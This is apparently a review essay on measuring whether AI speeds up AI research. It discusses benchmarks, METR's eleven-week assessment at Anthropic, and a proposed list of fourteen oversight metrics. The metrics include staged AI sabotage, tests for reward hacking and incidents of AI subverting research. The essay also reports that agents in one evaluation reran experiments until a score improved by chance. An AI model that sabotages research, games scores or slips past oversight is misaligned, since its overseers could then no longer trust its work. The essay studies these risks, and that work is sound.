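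By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out that had apparently memorised the SDPO paper. This made the task easier, since the models no longer had to think of the idea. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. None of the models matched the original, and Fable 5 fell short even when given the text of the paper.

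This result counts against the view that agents have mastered the engineering and lack only ideas, because these agents had the idea and still couldn't make it work as well as its inventors did. The engineering in the shadow evaluations was easier in one respect, because the code only had to run and give an answer. A new training method has to perform well, which can take a lot of tuning and a good sense of why an attempt is failing. Perhaps implementation and judgement are harder to separate than the 2024 interviews suggested.

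InnovationEval has so far used just one paper, so it can't show how agents would do on AI research in general. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "not yet", and add that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

### Evidence that agents are gaining judgement

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence against the judgement objection. It measures how well a model designs experiments on a fixed problem and learns from their results, which is one part of research taste. The model decides which experiment to run, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code and runs it. The test has eight unpublished tasks, with a limit of 40 hours on an H100 GPU or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever is reached first.

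Sherburn measures taste by how much computation a researcher saves. A model that matches a human expert's result with half the experimental computing has twice the expert's taste by this measure. Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, at least two on each, and Sherburn used the best attempt as the human baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline by a factor of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its low end is above the best human attempt.

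How fast this skill is growing depends on how it is measured. The leading models' taste, measured by computation saved, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by final score, it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both can be true because scores usually rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better model may reach the expert's score much sooner without ending up far ahead. Forecasters should probably be careful about extending the three-month trend.

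TasteVal and the shadow evaluations conflict less than they seem to, partly because Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8. Each TasteVal task also has a score, so the model can tell when an approach is failing. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to judge this from reviews and their own sense of the field, and they did it badly. Current models may therefore already have better judgement than experts when they have a score to guide them, but still have poor judgement without one. None of the three tests measured the further skill of choosing which problem to work on, because the researchers always supplied the problem.

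### Experiments need chips

Even if agents acquire good judgement, their experiments will still need chips. A developer can start a thousand more copies of an agent in minutes, but it can't get a thousand more GPUs that quickly. If all the copies have experiments to run, most of them will wait in a queue. The agents themselves also run on chips, which are then unavailable for experiments. Some of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 saw this as a possible obstacle to automation.

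Small experiments can't always replace large ones. One interviewee noted that important new methods may fail on small models and work only on very large ones. An agent can't discover that such a method works without a large run, however clever it is.

Some experiments also have to wait for others. If each large training run takes a month and its result determines the design of the next, the developer gets twelve rounds a year, whether it employs a hundred agents or a million. In a report summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Philip Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, similarly argues that limits on how much AI research can run in parallel could delay or even prevent a technological singularity, meaning runaway growth driven by AI.

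Kapoor and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who both worked on the shadow evaluations, make the point more generally in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. If several obstacles remain, even a hundredfold speedup in the parts that AI can do would raise the overall pace only a little, because the slowest part would still limit it. This is known as Amdahl's law. Kapoor and Narayanan name a shortage of computing power and the need for real-world data as possible obstacles, and they expect others that nobody has noticed because they aren't yet slowing research.

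The shadow evaluations lend this objection little support. The agents stopped before using up their resources, and the reviewers criticised their choice of experiments, not the number. A shortage of chips would matter more for agents that chose experiments well. But TasteVal suggests that such agents would need fewer chips for each discovery, so better judgement can make up for part of the shortage.

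### More experiments from the same chips

Infrastructure engineering provides a good reply to the chip objection, because training software that runs twice as fast allows twice as many experiments on the same chips. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this. They write that efficiency is easy to verify, that progress on it has been rapid, and that companies already use agents for it productively. But they don't think faster progress on such narrow tasks will lead to explosive progress overall.

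Faster software can also help when experiments have to run one after another, where adding more agents can't. With the average speedup that InfraRSI achieved on its four training jobs, a month-long run would take about 16 days, and a developer whose code had as much room for improvement would get through 22 rounds of experiments a year instead of 12. But some improvements don't shorten individual runs. Larger batches in a serving engine, for example, let a chip produce more tokens in total, but each user's answer arrives no sooner.

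More experiments also help an agent less if it chooses them badly. In InnovationEval, the agents spent part of their GPU time repeating runs until one scored better by chance. With training software twice as fast, they could have repeated twice as many runs. Better infrastructure therefore helps a developer most when its researchers, human or AI, already have good judgement. The two views differ mainly on how soon agents will have it.

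If agents were already making AI much more efficient, one might expect public efficiency records to be improving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked seven such records up to August, including those for training a small language model and an image classifier, for data compression, and for the chess program Stockfish. None had clearly accelerated, although AI had contributed to two of them. By contrast, discoveries in mathematics and of security flaws had visibly sped up.

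Public records may miss a lot, though, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has little reason to tell its competitors.

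## The view that acceleration must be measured inside companies

Because so much of the evidence is private, some researchers think that how much AI speeds up AI development has to be measured inside the companies. They can accept the scores on infrastructure benchmarks and the failures in the shadow evaluations. Both kinds of test show what an agent can do with an assigned task, but not how much sooner a company's staff and agents together produce its next model.

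### Why a task score is not a speedup

An agent that can complete 40% of an engineer's tasks could save anywhere from none to 40% of the engineer's working week, depending on how long its work takes to check. If its failures are obvious at once, as they usually are with a kernel that runs too slowly, the engineer can give it every task and keep what works. If checking each answer takes as long as writing it, the agent saves no time, even though its score is still 40%.

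*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) gives several reasons to expect a gap between benchmark scores and real productivity. Research inside a company has vaguer goals than a benchmark task, takes longer and depends on other people's projects. A rising score therefore shows that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. Scores can be too high because public tasks leak into training data. They can also understate AI's usefulness, since most benchmarks test an agent working alone, while companies pair agents with people who can catch their mistakes.

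Tests also reveal little more once models score close to the maximum, which is called saturation. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests. In the risk report itself, which covers the risks from its models, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less conviction than before.

The case for looking inside companies also came up at a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) hosted in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. CSET's report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), arranges the tasks of AI R&D as a ladder. The lowest rung covers software and hardware engineering, performance optimisation and managing computing clusters, so it includes nearly all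 infrastructure work. The higher rungs are, in ascending order, running experiments, coming up with ideas for them, and strategy and leadership.

Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs in January 2026. TasteVal and InnovationEval have since begun to test parts of them. But full automation requires every rung, and Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little data about the upper ones until shortly before AI reaches them. A company's research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the company deployed the resulting systems externally.

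### What a company could record

Companies already have much of the evidence Toner and colleagues want. The researchers suggest tracking how a company divides its spending between staff, agents and computing, how large the tasks it delegates to AI are, and how long it keeps its best model to itself before releasing it. Hiring could also be informative, since a company that lays off junior engineers while recruiting scientists probably expects AI to take over the engineering first. These signs appear later than benchmark scores, but they reflect real use.

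Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, proposed fourteen metrics in March 2026. Several are about oversight, meaning people's ability to understand and correct the research process, because faster research is more dangerous if nobody can keep up with it.

| Metric | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. Scores on tests of AI R&D tasks | Whether AI could do the work, and whether it is improving faster at capabilities research than at safety research |
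| 2. Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything |
| 3. Staged sabotage by an AI told to attempt it | How often the company's safeguards would catch it |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as reward hacking | How closely people need to watch the models |
| 5. Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score | How fast AI is progressing |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much faster people think AI makes them, by task and team |
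| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run | Whether AI is moving into the direction of research |
| 8. Software that tracks researchers' time | Whether people are moving from doing the work to directing and checking AI |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work, by level of human review | Whether oversight is keeping up |
| 10. Real incidents of AI subverting research | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
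| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people can do the same work, and whether AI helps some far more than others |
| 12. Division of computing between activities | Whether more of it goes to running AI models inside the company |
| 13. Computing as a share of R&D spending | Whether machines are replacing labour |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much autonomy the company gives it |

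Chan and colleagues don't think any one of these measures is enough. The number of researchers, for example, could rise just before full automation, because people become more valuable while AI can do everything except their part of the job.

Staff surveys are relatively easy to run, but their results are hard to interpret. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were that large. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which used a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

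Counting output avoids relying on people's impressions but has its own problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The argument depends on a line of code being worth as much and doing as much as it did before 2025, which is doubtful when agents write most of the code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

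### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt so far to observe the process directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR also saw employee surveys but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

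The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI maintains, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A set of notes on the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that Anthropic's version combines about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The difficulty is that no model has taken every test. The index gets around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from whatever scores exist. In a standard form of the method,

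expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Analysts can then plot each model's ability against its date and fit two straight lines, one before a chosen break and one after. The ratio of the slopes is the acceleration.

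METR dated the break to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the index has since risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only some of the uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on the method. Under other reasonable choices of analysis, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

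METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress went from 1 to 1.9, 80% of the increase would be 0.72, for a total of 1.72, which is consistent with the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues use in their forecast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It calls the whole judgement substantially uncertain.

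METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic saw signs that this might change soon. This fits the shadow evaluations well. An agent can be bad at running a research project alone and still greatly speed up the people who run one. So if METR is right about the acceleration, poor results on tests of full autonomy are weak evidence that AI isn't speeding up research.

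### The missing evidence

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. It had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

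The loss of detail about bottlenecks is particularly unfortunate. Mowshowitz (2026), summarising the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This finding bears directly on the objection that a shortage of chips will hold research back, but sceptics can't examine the details behind it.

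Publishing the redacted evidence might not have produced agreement. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. But publication would have let other experts try to interpret it.

METR also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed two pressures on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

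### Anthropic's own threshold

Whether the number is slightly below two or slightly above matters more than it should, because Anthropic has written a factor of two into its safety policy. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when two conditions hold:

- The company observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
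- It is plausible that AI's automation of research is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems. In the private version of the risk report, which METR read, Anthropic was less sure about the speedup. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than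 "less than two".

METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

In early November Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that the company already had. On November 10, in an amended filing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. But because Anthropic has declared only that it expects dramatic acceleration, not that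 it has measured it, the announcement doesn't independently confirm METR's number.

### Whether the doubling is real

METR's index, the AECI, consists of benchmark scores, which this view considers inadequate for measuring acceleration. That objection is only partly fair, because the AECI measures the models that development produces. When a model does well on an infrastructure benchmark, an observer still has to guess how much that ability speeds up development. The AECI doesn't require that guess. If each year's models improve on the last by twice as much as they used to, progress has sped up, whatever the cause.

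But the index shares some of the weaknesses of the tests in it. Most of the tests are well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest for developers to train on, so progress on messier work may be slower. Saturation is also a problem. On a benchmark with *a* = 1 in the formula above, a model's expected score rises from 50% to 73% as its ability goes from *D* to *D* + 1, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% as its ability goes from *D* + 4 to *D* + 5. A few faulty questions could hide or imitate a difference that small, and scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly in that range.

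The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer's page of short posts, replots METR's chart with different groups of models. dprkay found that the data fit quite well if there was one substantial jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and the slope was 1.63 times as steep from then on. A jump from making a model bigger may not happen again, so on this reading the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate.

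The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious objection in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

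An April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI offers some support for this. Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it studied, and reasoning models seemed to be driving it. METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025 is also compatible with this explanation. However, METR saw internal estimates of algorithmic progress that nostalgebraist couldn't see, and these may have pointed to AI as the cause. If the acceleration was a late benefit from reasoning, the index should keep rising steadily at its new rate, whereas help from ever better models should make it rise faster and faster.

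Even if research inside Anthropic really has sped up, AI may deserve less of the credit than METR gives it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula much like Cotra's, from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

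If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its compute, progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labour alone would have sped it up by only 46%, less than half of the total increase. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below 50% once growth in R&D compute is included. METR is confident about training compute, but that doesn't fully settle the question, because experiments use compute too.

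It is debatable whether the extra computing should count against AI, since on Tadepalli's account AI is the reason the company wanted it. But whether the acceleration depended on extra computing matters a lot to forecasters, because a loop that needs twice the chips every time labour doubles will slow down when the chips run out, unlike one that runs on labour alone.

### One company

METR studied only Anthropic, and there are reasons to think Anthropic is unusual. METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included all developers' models, and it gives two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

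A doubling at Anthropic also would not mean that AI as a whole is progressing twice as fast, because a company that is catching up can move faster than the field. Revenue growth shows a similar effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. The total sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold, became a bigger part of it.

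Studying more companies would help with this, but it might not settle the wider disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away almost any observation. If AI takes over more and more research tasks, the first group can expect the trend to continue, while the second can say that AI is automating the easy tasks first and will stall on the harder ones. A bottleneck that hasn't appeared may not exist, or it may not matter yet. Direct observation is much better at showing how fast research is moving now than when it will stop speeding up.

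### Where infrastructure work would appear

METR's published assessment has no separate figures for the stages of model training, as Bot Mutiny notes. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the acceleration came from infrastructure engineering, such as faster kernels or serving engines, and how much came from other work, such as better training data. Anthropic may know, and METR may have seen a breakdown that it didn't publish.

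The usual ways of measuring AI progress would also tend to hide acceleration. The compute efficiency metric that Chan and colleagues propose counts the arithmetic operations needed to reach a given score. A faster kernel, such as AlphaEvolve's for training Gemini, saves time, but if it performs the same operations, the metric doesn't change. The gain appears instead as extra compute, because the same chips can perform more operations in a month.

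METR found that growth in training compute didn't speed up. If METR counted that compute in operations, better infrastructure software can't have contributed much to the acceleration by allowing larger training runs. It could still have contributed by letting researchers run more experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, this gain would be part of R&D compute, so some of the apparent effect of buying chips might come from agents getting more out of the chips Anthropic already had.

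Of the fourteen metrics, time tracking comes closest to covering infrastructure engineering, because one of its categories is setting up infrastructure and tools. It would show how many hours people still spend on that work. None of the metrics directly measures how much useful work a company gets out of each chip.

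## Which parts of the work the benchmarks cover

Infrastructure benchmarks measure how much more work an agent can get out of a chip. People who accept the same scores disagree about whether the tasks resemble what infrastructure engineers actually do, and therefore about what the scores mean for the job as a whole.

Φ-Bench, which Ding and colleagues released in September 2026, is the broadest benchmark of AI infrastructure engineering. It covers many more topics than earlier benchmarks, but mostly through small tasks on a single GPU.

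### How Φ-Bench chose its tasks

Ding and colleagues started from 2,260 research papers and 1,852 public code repositories. An agent labelled the useful material with 410 tags, which the researchers grouped into 62 topics and nine domains. The domains are training, inference and serving, compression, kernels, input and output, hardware and edge devices (such as phones), data infrastructure, system optimisation, and system assurance.

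They then made 5,215 candidate tasks by undoing a change that engineers had made to a real project, removing a piece of working code, or having experts write a task from a research paper. They kept only 85. A performance task needed a human solution that was reliably at least 1.1 times as fast as the baseline. A task to add a feature needed a human solution that passed every test and starting code that failed at least one. Experts made the final selection, which covers 52 of the 62 topics.

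The tasks come in three formats:

- Kernel function completion (55 tasks): the agent writes or speeds up one function in one file.
- Long-horizon implementation (20 tasks): the agent gets a request like those that users post on a project's website, and usually has to change several files.
- End-to-end optimisation (10 tasks): the agent gets a workload and a performance goal, and may change anything in the repository.

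Each task runs on one NVIDIA H20 GPU, a less powerful variant of the H100, and according to *Infrathon* most runs last no more than 1.5 hours.

Covering 52 of 62 topics is impressive, but the topics describe what people publish, and engineers may spend their time quite differently. There is no good public data on how they spend it, though the time tracking that Chan and colleagues propose for AI companies would supply some. The selection rules also exclude a lot of real work, because they keep a task only if a program can judge the result on one GPU. An improvement that takes three weeks of training to show up is excluded, however important it is.

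### The results

Ding and colleagues tested eight models at their highest reasoning effort, running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and the others in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 36.53%.

| Model | Overall | End-to-end optimisation | Long implementation | Kernel completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.53% | 62.94% | 21.60% | 37.16% |
| Kimi K3 | 28.12% | 56.41% | 19.55% | 26.09% |
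| Qwen3.8-Max | 27.73% | 44.10% | 16.61% | 28.79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.51% | 40.33% | 13.98% | 25.46% |
| GLM 5.2 | 21.92% | 25.11% | 13.65% | 24.35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.58% | 22.74% | 13.46% | 18.14% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 16.07% | 20.40% | 12.79% | 16.47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.31% | 1.97% | 11.45% | 16.05% |

On performance tasks, an agent that only matches the human solution gets zero, so Opus 5's overall score of 36.53% isn't the share of tasks it completed. It also isn't the share of the job Opus 5 can do, because every task has the same weight and kernel completion makes up nearly two-thirds of the score.

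Scores varied widely between domains. Opus 5 got 57.1% on input and output and 56.4% on training, but only 15.7% on compression. No model scored above 5.4% on hardware and edge work, which Ding and colleagues take as a sign that current models don't understand hardware well enough. Domains have only about nine tasks on average, so small differences between models mean little. Qwen3.7-Max got the best hardware score but came seventh overall. However, all eight models scored close to zero on hardware, which is harder to attribute to chance.

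### Why open-ended optimisation scored highest

Seven of the eight models got their best scores on end-to-end optimisation, even though nobody tells the agents what to change in those tasks. All eight did worse on long implementation tasks than on kernel tasks.

The test's design is part of the explanation. There are only ten end-to-end tasks, so one complete success adds ten percentage points. Agents could also make up to 16 submissions on these tasks and keep the best, while kernel tasks allowed only one. In a separate experiment with 24 rounds on one task, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max started badly and improved quickly once they had feedback. Scoring also matters, because a partial speedup can earn partial credit, but a new feature that fails one test out of fifty earns nothing.

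So the table is weak evidence that agents are better at open-ended optimisation than at writing kernels. It does show that the best models can use repeated measurements well, which is the ability that proponents of rapid acceleration emphasise.

The low implementation scores also need careful interpretation, because agents do much better on another test of adding features. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) turned recent changes to SGLang, an open-source serving engine, into 53 tasks. The median human solution changes 553 lines in seven files. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 75% of the tasks on average, compared with 21.60% and 13.98% on Φ-Bench's long implementation tasks. The two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because SWE-Serve gives full credit for a feature that works, while some of Φ-Bench's implementation tasks require the agent to beat a human's speedup.

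SWE-Serve also shows that feature work can pass other tests and still fail in a running system. For 19 of the tasks, Williams and colleagues start a live server with a real model and send it requests. In those tasks, 45.9% of the agents' patches passed every test, but 69.4% would have passed without the live-server tests. So about a third of the patches that passed every other test failed on the live server.

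Agents also did better when a task's tests covered only one part of the engine, such as scheduling or running the model. They completed 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 47.7% of tasks whose tests covered several parts. This fits the gap between kernels and long implementation in Φ-Bench. A kernel has a fixed set of inputs and outputs, whereas a new feature has to work with code that the agent may not have read.

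### One task: serving many custom models

One of Φ-Bench's long implementation tasks involves multi-LoRA serving in vLLM. LoRA is a cheap way to customise a model. A company that wants a separate version for each of its customers could store a full copy of the weights for each one, but that would use an enormous amount of memory. With LoRA it keeps a single shared model and gives each customer an adapter, which is a pair of small matrices, *A* and *B*. If *W* is one of the model's own matrices and *x* is the data for a token, the layer computes

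*y* = *Wx* + *s* · *B*(*Ax*)

where *s* is a scaling factor. *A* shrinks the token's data to a short list of numbers, and *B* expands it again. Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the short list has 16 numbers. *W* then contains about 16.8 million weights and the adapter only about 131,000, or 128 times fewer.

The task is difficult because a batch contains tokens from many customers, so different tokens need different adapters. The work is also memory-bound, because the shrink step does only about 16 operations per byte of token data it reads (about 2 × 4,096 × 16 operations and 2 × 4,096 bytes per token). A good implementation therefore reads each token's data once, reuses an adapter's matrices for all the tokens that need them, and avoids starting a separate kernel for every adapter.

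The agent starts with a working but slow implementation. It has to speed up the shrink and expand steps for thousands of tokens without changing what they compute. The inputs are 16-bit numbers, but the sums must use 32 bits, and tokens without an adapter must stay unchanged. After each submission, the agent learns whether its code was correct, how fast it ran and how many tries remain, and it has to write an analysis before continuing. The best valid version goes to a final evaluation.

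This is realistic work, and a faster version would be useful to anyone who serves many adapters. But an engineer building such a service from scratch would first have to decide which adapters to keep in GPU memory, how to group requests, and how long a customer with a rarely used adapter should wait. Here those decisions are already made, and only the adapter computation counts towards the score.

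The same is true of an example of end-to-end optimisation from Ding and colleagues. The agent may edit the whole vLLM repository, but the goal is to speed up a single attention call, and only that call is timed. The formats therefore differ more in how much code the agent may change than in how much of the system the test measures. Some tasks are broader. In one, the agent has to train the best small mixture-of-experts model it can with a fixed amount of computation, which is close to AI research.

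### What set the best model apart

Ding and colleagues used that training task to find out why Opus 5 did better than Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The score was bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The three models differed mainly in how they ran experiments.

Opus 5 first checked that a short local run gave nearly the same result as the official measurement, then used such runs to reject bad ideas before submitting. The weaker models mostly used their submissions to find bugs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro compiled part of its model without checking that the saved copy would still load, and wasted a submission when the copy failed to load.

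Opus 5 was also better at telling real effects from noise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often changed several things at once, so its results couldn't show which change had mattered. Qwen3.7-Max changed one thing at a time, but many of the differences were no larger than random variation. When Opus 5 changed how the learning rate (the size of each weight update) fell during training, its score worsened from 1.3646 to 1.3932. It treated the difference as real because the two runs had used the same random seed and number of steps. It guessed that the training run had spent too long at very low learning rates, and tried a schedule that avoided this, which improved the score to 1.3248.

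Finally, Opus 5 was careful to identify what caused its results. When one change seemed to make training much slower, it found that editing the code had forced the compiler to redo work it normally saves between runs. Opus 5 repeated the comparison under equal conditions and kept the change, because the slowdown disappeared and the score was better than before.

Good experimenters have these habits, and the agents in the shadow evaluations mostly lacked them. But this analysis covers one task and three models, and Opus 5 may also have won for other reasons, such as knowing more about training.

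*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that realistic testing itself matters. It had agents build complete serving engines, and one possible improvement was speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks all the guesses in one pass. In one version, the guesses are copied from earlier text, which works well when answers repeat parts of the prompt, as edited code does. Opus 5 tested this version on random text, which has nothing useful to copy, saw no benefit and dropped it. The newer Opus 5.5 also saw no benefit at first, but then it looked at 60 real replies, fixed its test and adopted the method.

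Zhong and colleagues resumed Opus 5's run from a saved point and let it continue for two hours, once with feedback from real replies and once without. Only the run with feedback adopted speculative decoding again, and its server scored 1.13 to 1.31 times as high as the other run's on their measure. So Opus 5, which experimented carefully on Φ-Bench, made a basic testing mistake here, and better data was enough to correct it.

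### Progress since Φ-Bench

The models tested in Φ-Bench are no longer the best available. ServerBench, released in November, tests Opus 5 and several newer models, so its results give some idea of how much models have improved.

Each agent gets a minimal, slow server, a fixed model and set of GPUs, and eight hours to build something better. The workload consists of recorded sessions from coding agents, with long shared prompts and requests that depend on earlier answers. The score is

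value of the tokens in requests that met the speed limits ÷ cost of the GPUs

Zhong and colleagues call this "dollars per dollar". The value is calculated from fixed prices per token, and the limits apply to the wait for the first token and the pace of the rest. The agent also chooses how many sessions to serve at once. More sessions produce more tokens, but tokens earn nothing if the server gets too slow.

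| Model served | Best existing engine | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E4B, one GPU | 0.61 | 1.15 | 2.47 | 0.55 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, two GPUs | 1.62 | 1.16 | 4.40 | 1.11 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, two GPUs | 1.47 | 0.62 | 2.64 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

Opus 5.5 scored 2.1 to 4.3 times as high as Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 2.6 to 3.8 times as high as GPT-6 Sol. Opus 5 beat the existing engines in one of three cases, and Opus 5.5 beat them in all three. Current models could therefore probably score well above Φ-Bench's 36.53%, and even ServerBench doesn't include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

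The comparison with existing engines somewhat favors the agents, because vLLM and SGLang have to serve hundreds of models to all kinds of users, while an agent's server needs to handle only one model and one kind of workload. Results also vary between runs. Opus 5.5's server for the 27B model scored 2.64 in the run shown in the table, but only 0.48 in another run. The agent's own test in that other run had given a score of 2.99, because it used an unusually light sample of the workload. Of the 33 combinations of agent and served model, 22 produced a system that passed all the checks, and 13 beat the best existing engine.

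### What a representative suite would need

Better models can score higher on all these tests, but that doesn't make the tests more like the job. Five parts of the job are especially hard to include in a benchmark.

| Part of the job | Coverage in 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Work across several machines | Partly covered | Systems with hundreds or thousands of chips |
| Private codebases | Absent | Large codebases that the model has never seen |
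| New hardware | Partly covered | A complete software stack for a new chip |
| Design choices without a reference solution | Partly covered | Choosing the goal as well as the design |
| Coordination with other engineers | Absent | Review, shared code and conflicting needs |

Tests on a single GPU leave out the communication between chips that large training runs depend on. *CommBench* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this communication with 101 tasks, some of them across several machines. With one attempt at each task, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 57.4% of the tasks, but its code was also at least 95% as fast as an expert's for only 30.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 45.5% when it could spend about the same amount of money on repeated attempts. These models are older than those in Φ-Bench, so current ones would probably do better.

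*FastKernels* (2026) notes that CommBench scores each program in isolation, so it can't show whether faster communication would speed up a whole model. Wu and colleagues' RSIBench-Infra does test whole systems, and 5 of its 20 tasks use more than one machine. The largest uses 32 chips, far fewer than the thousands in a large training run.

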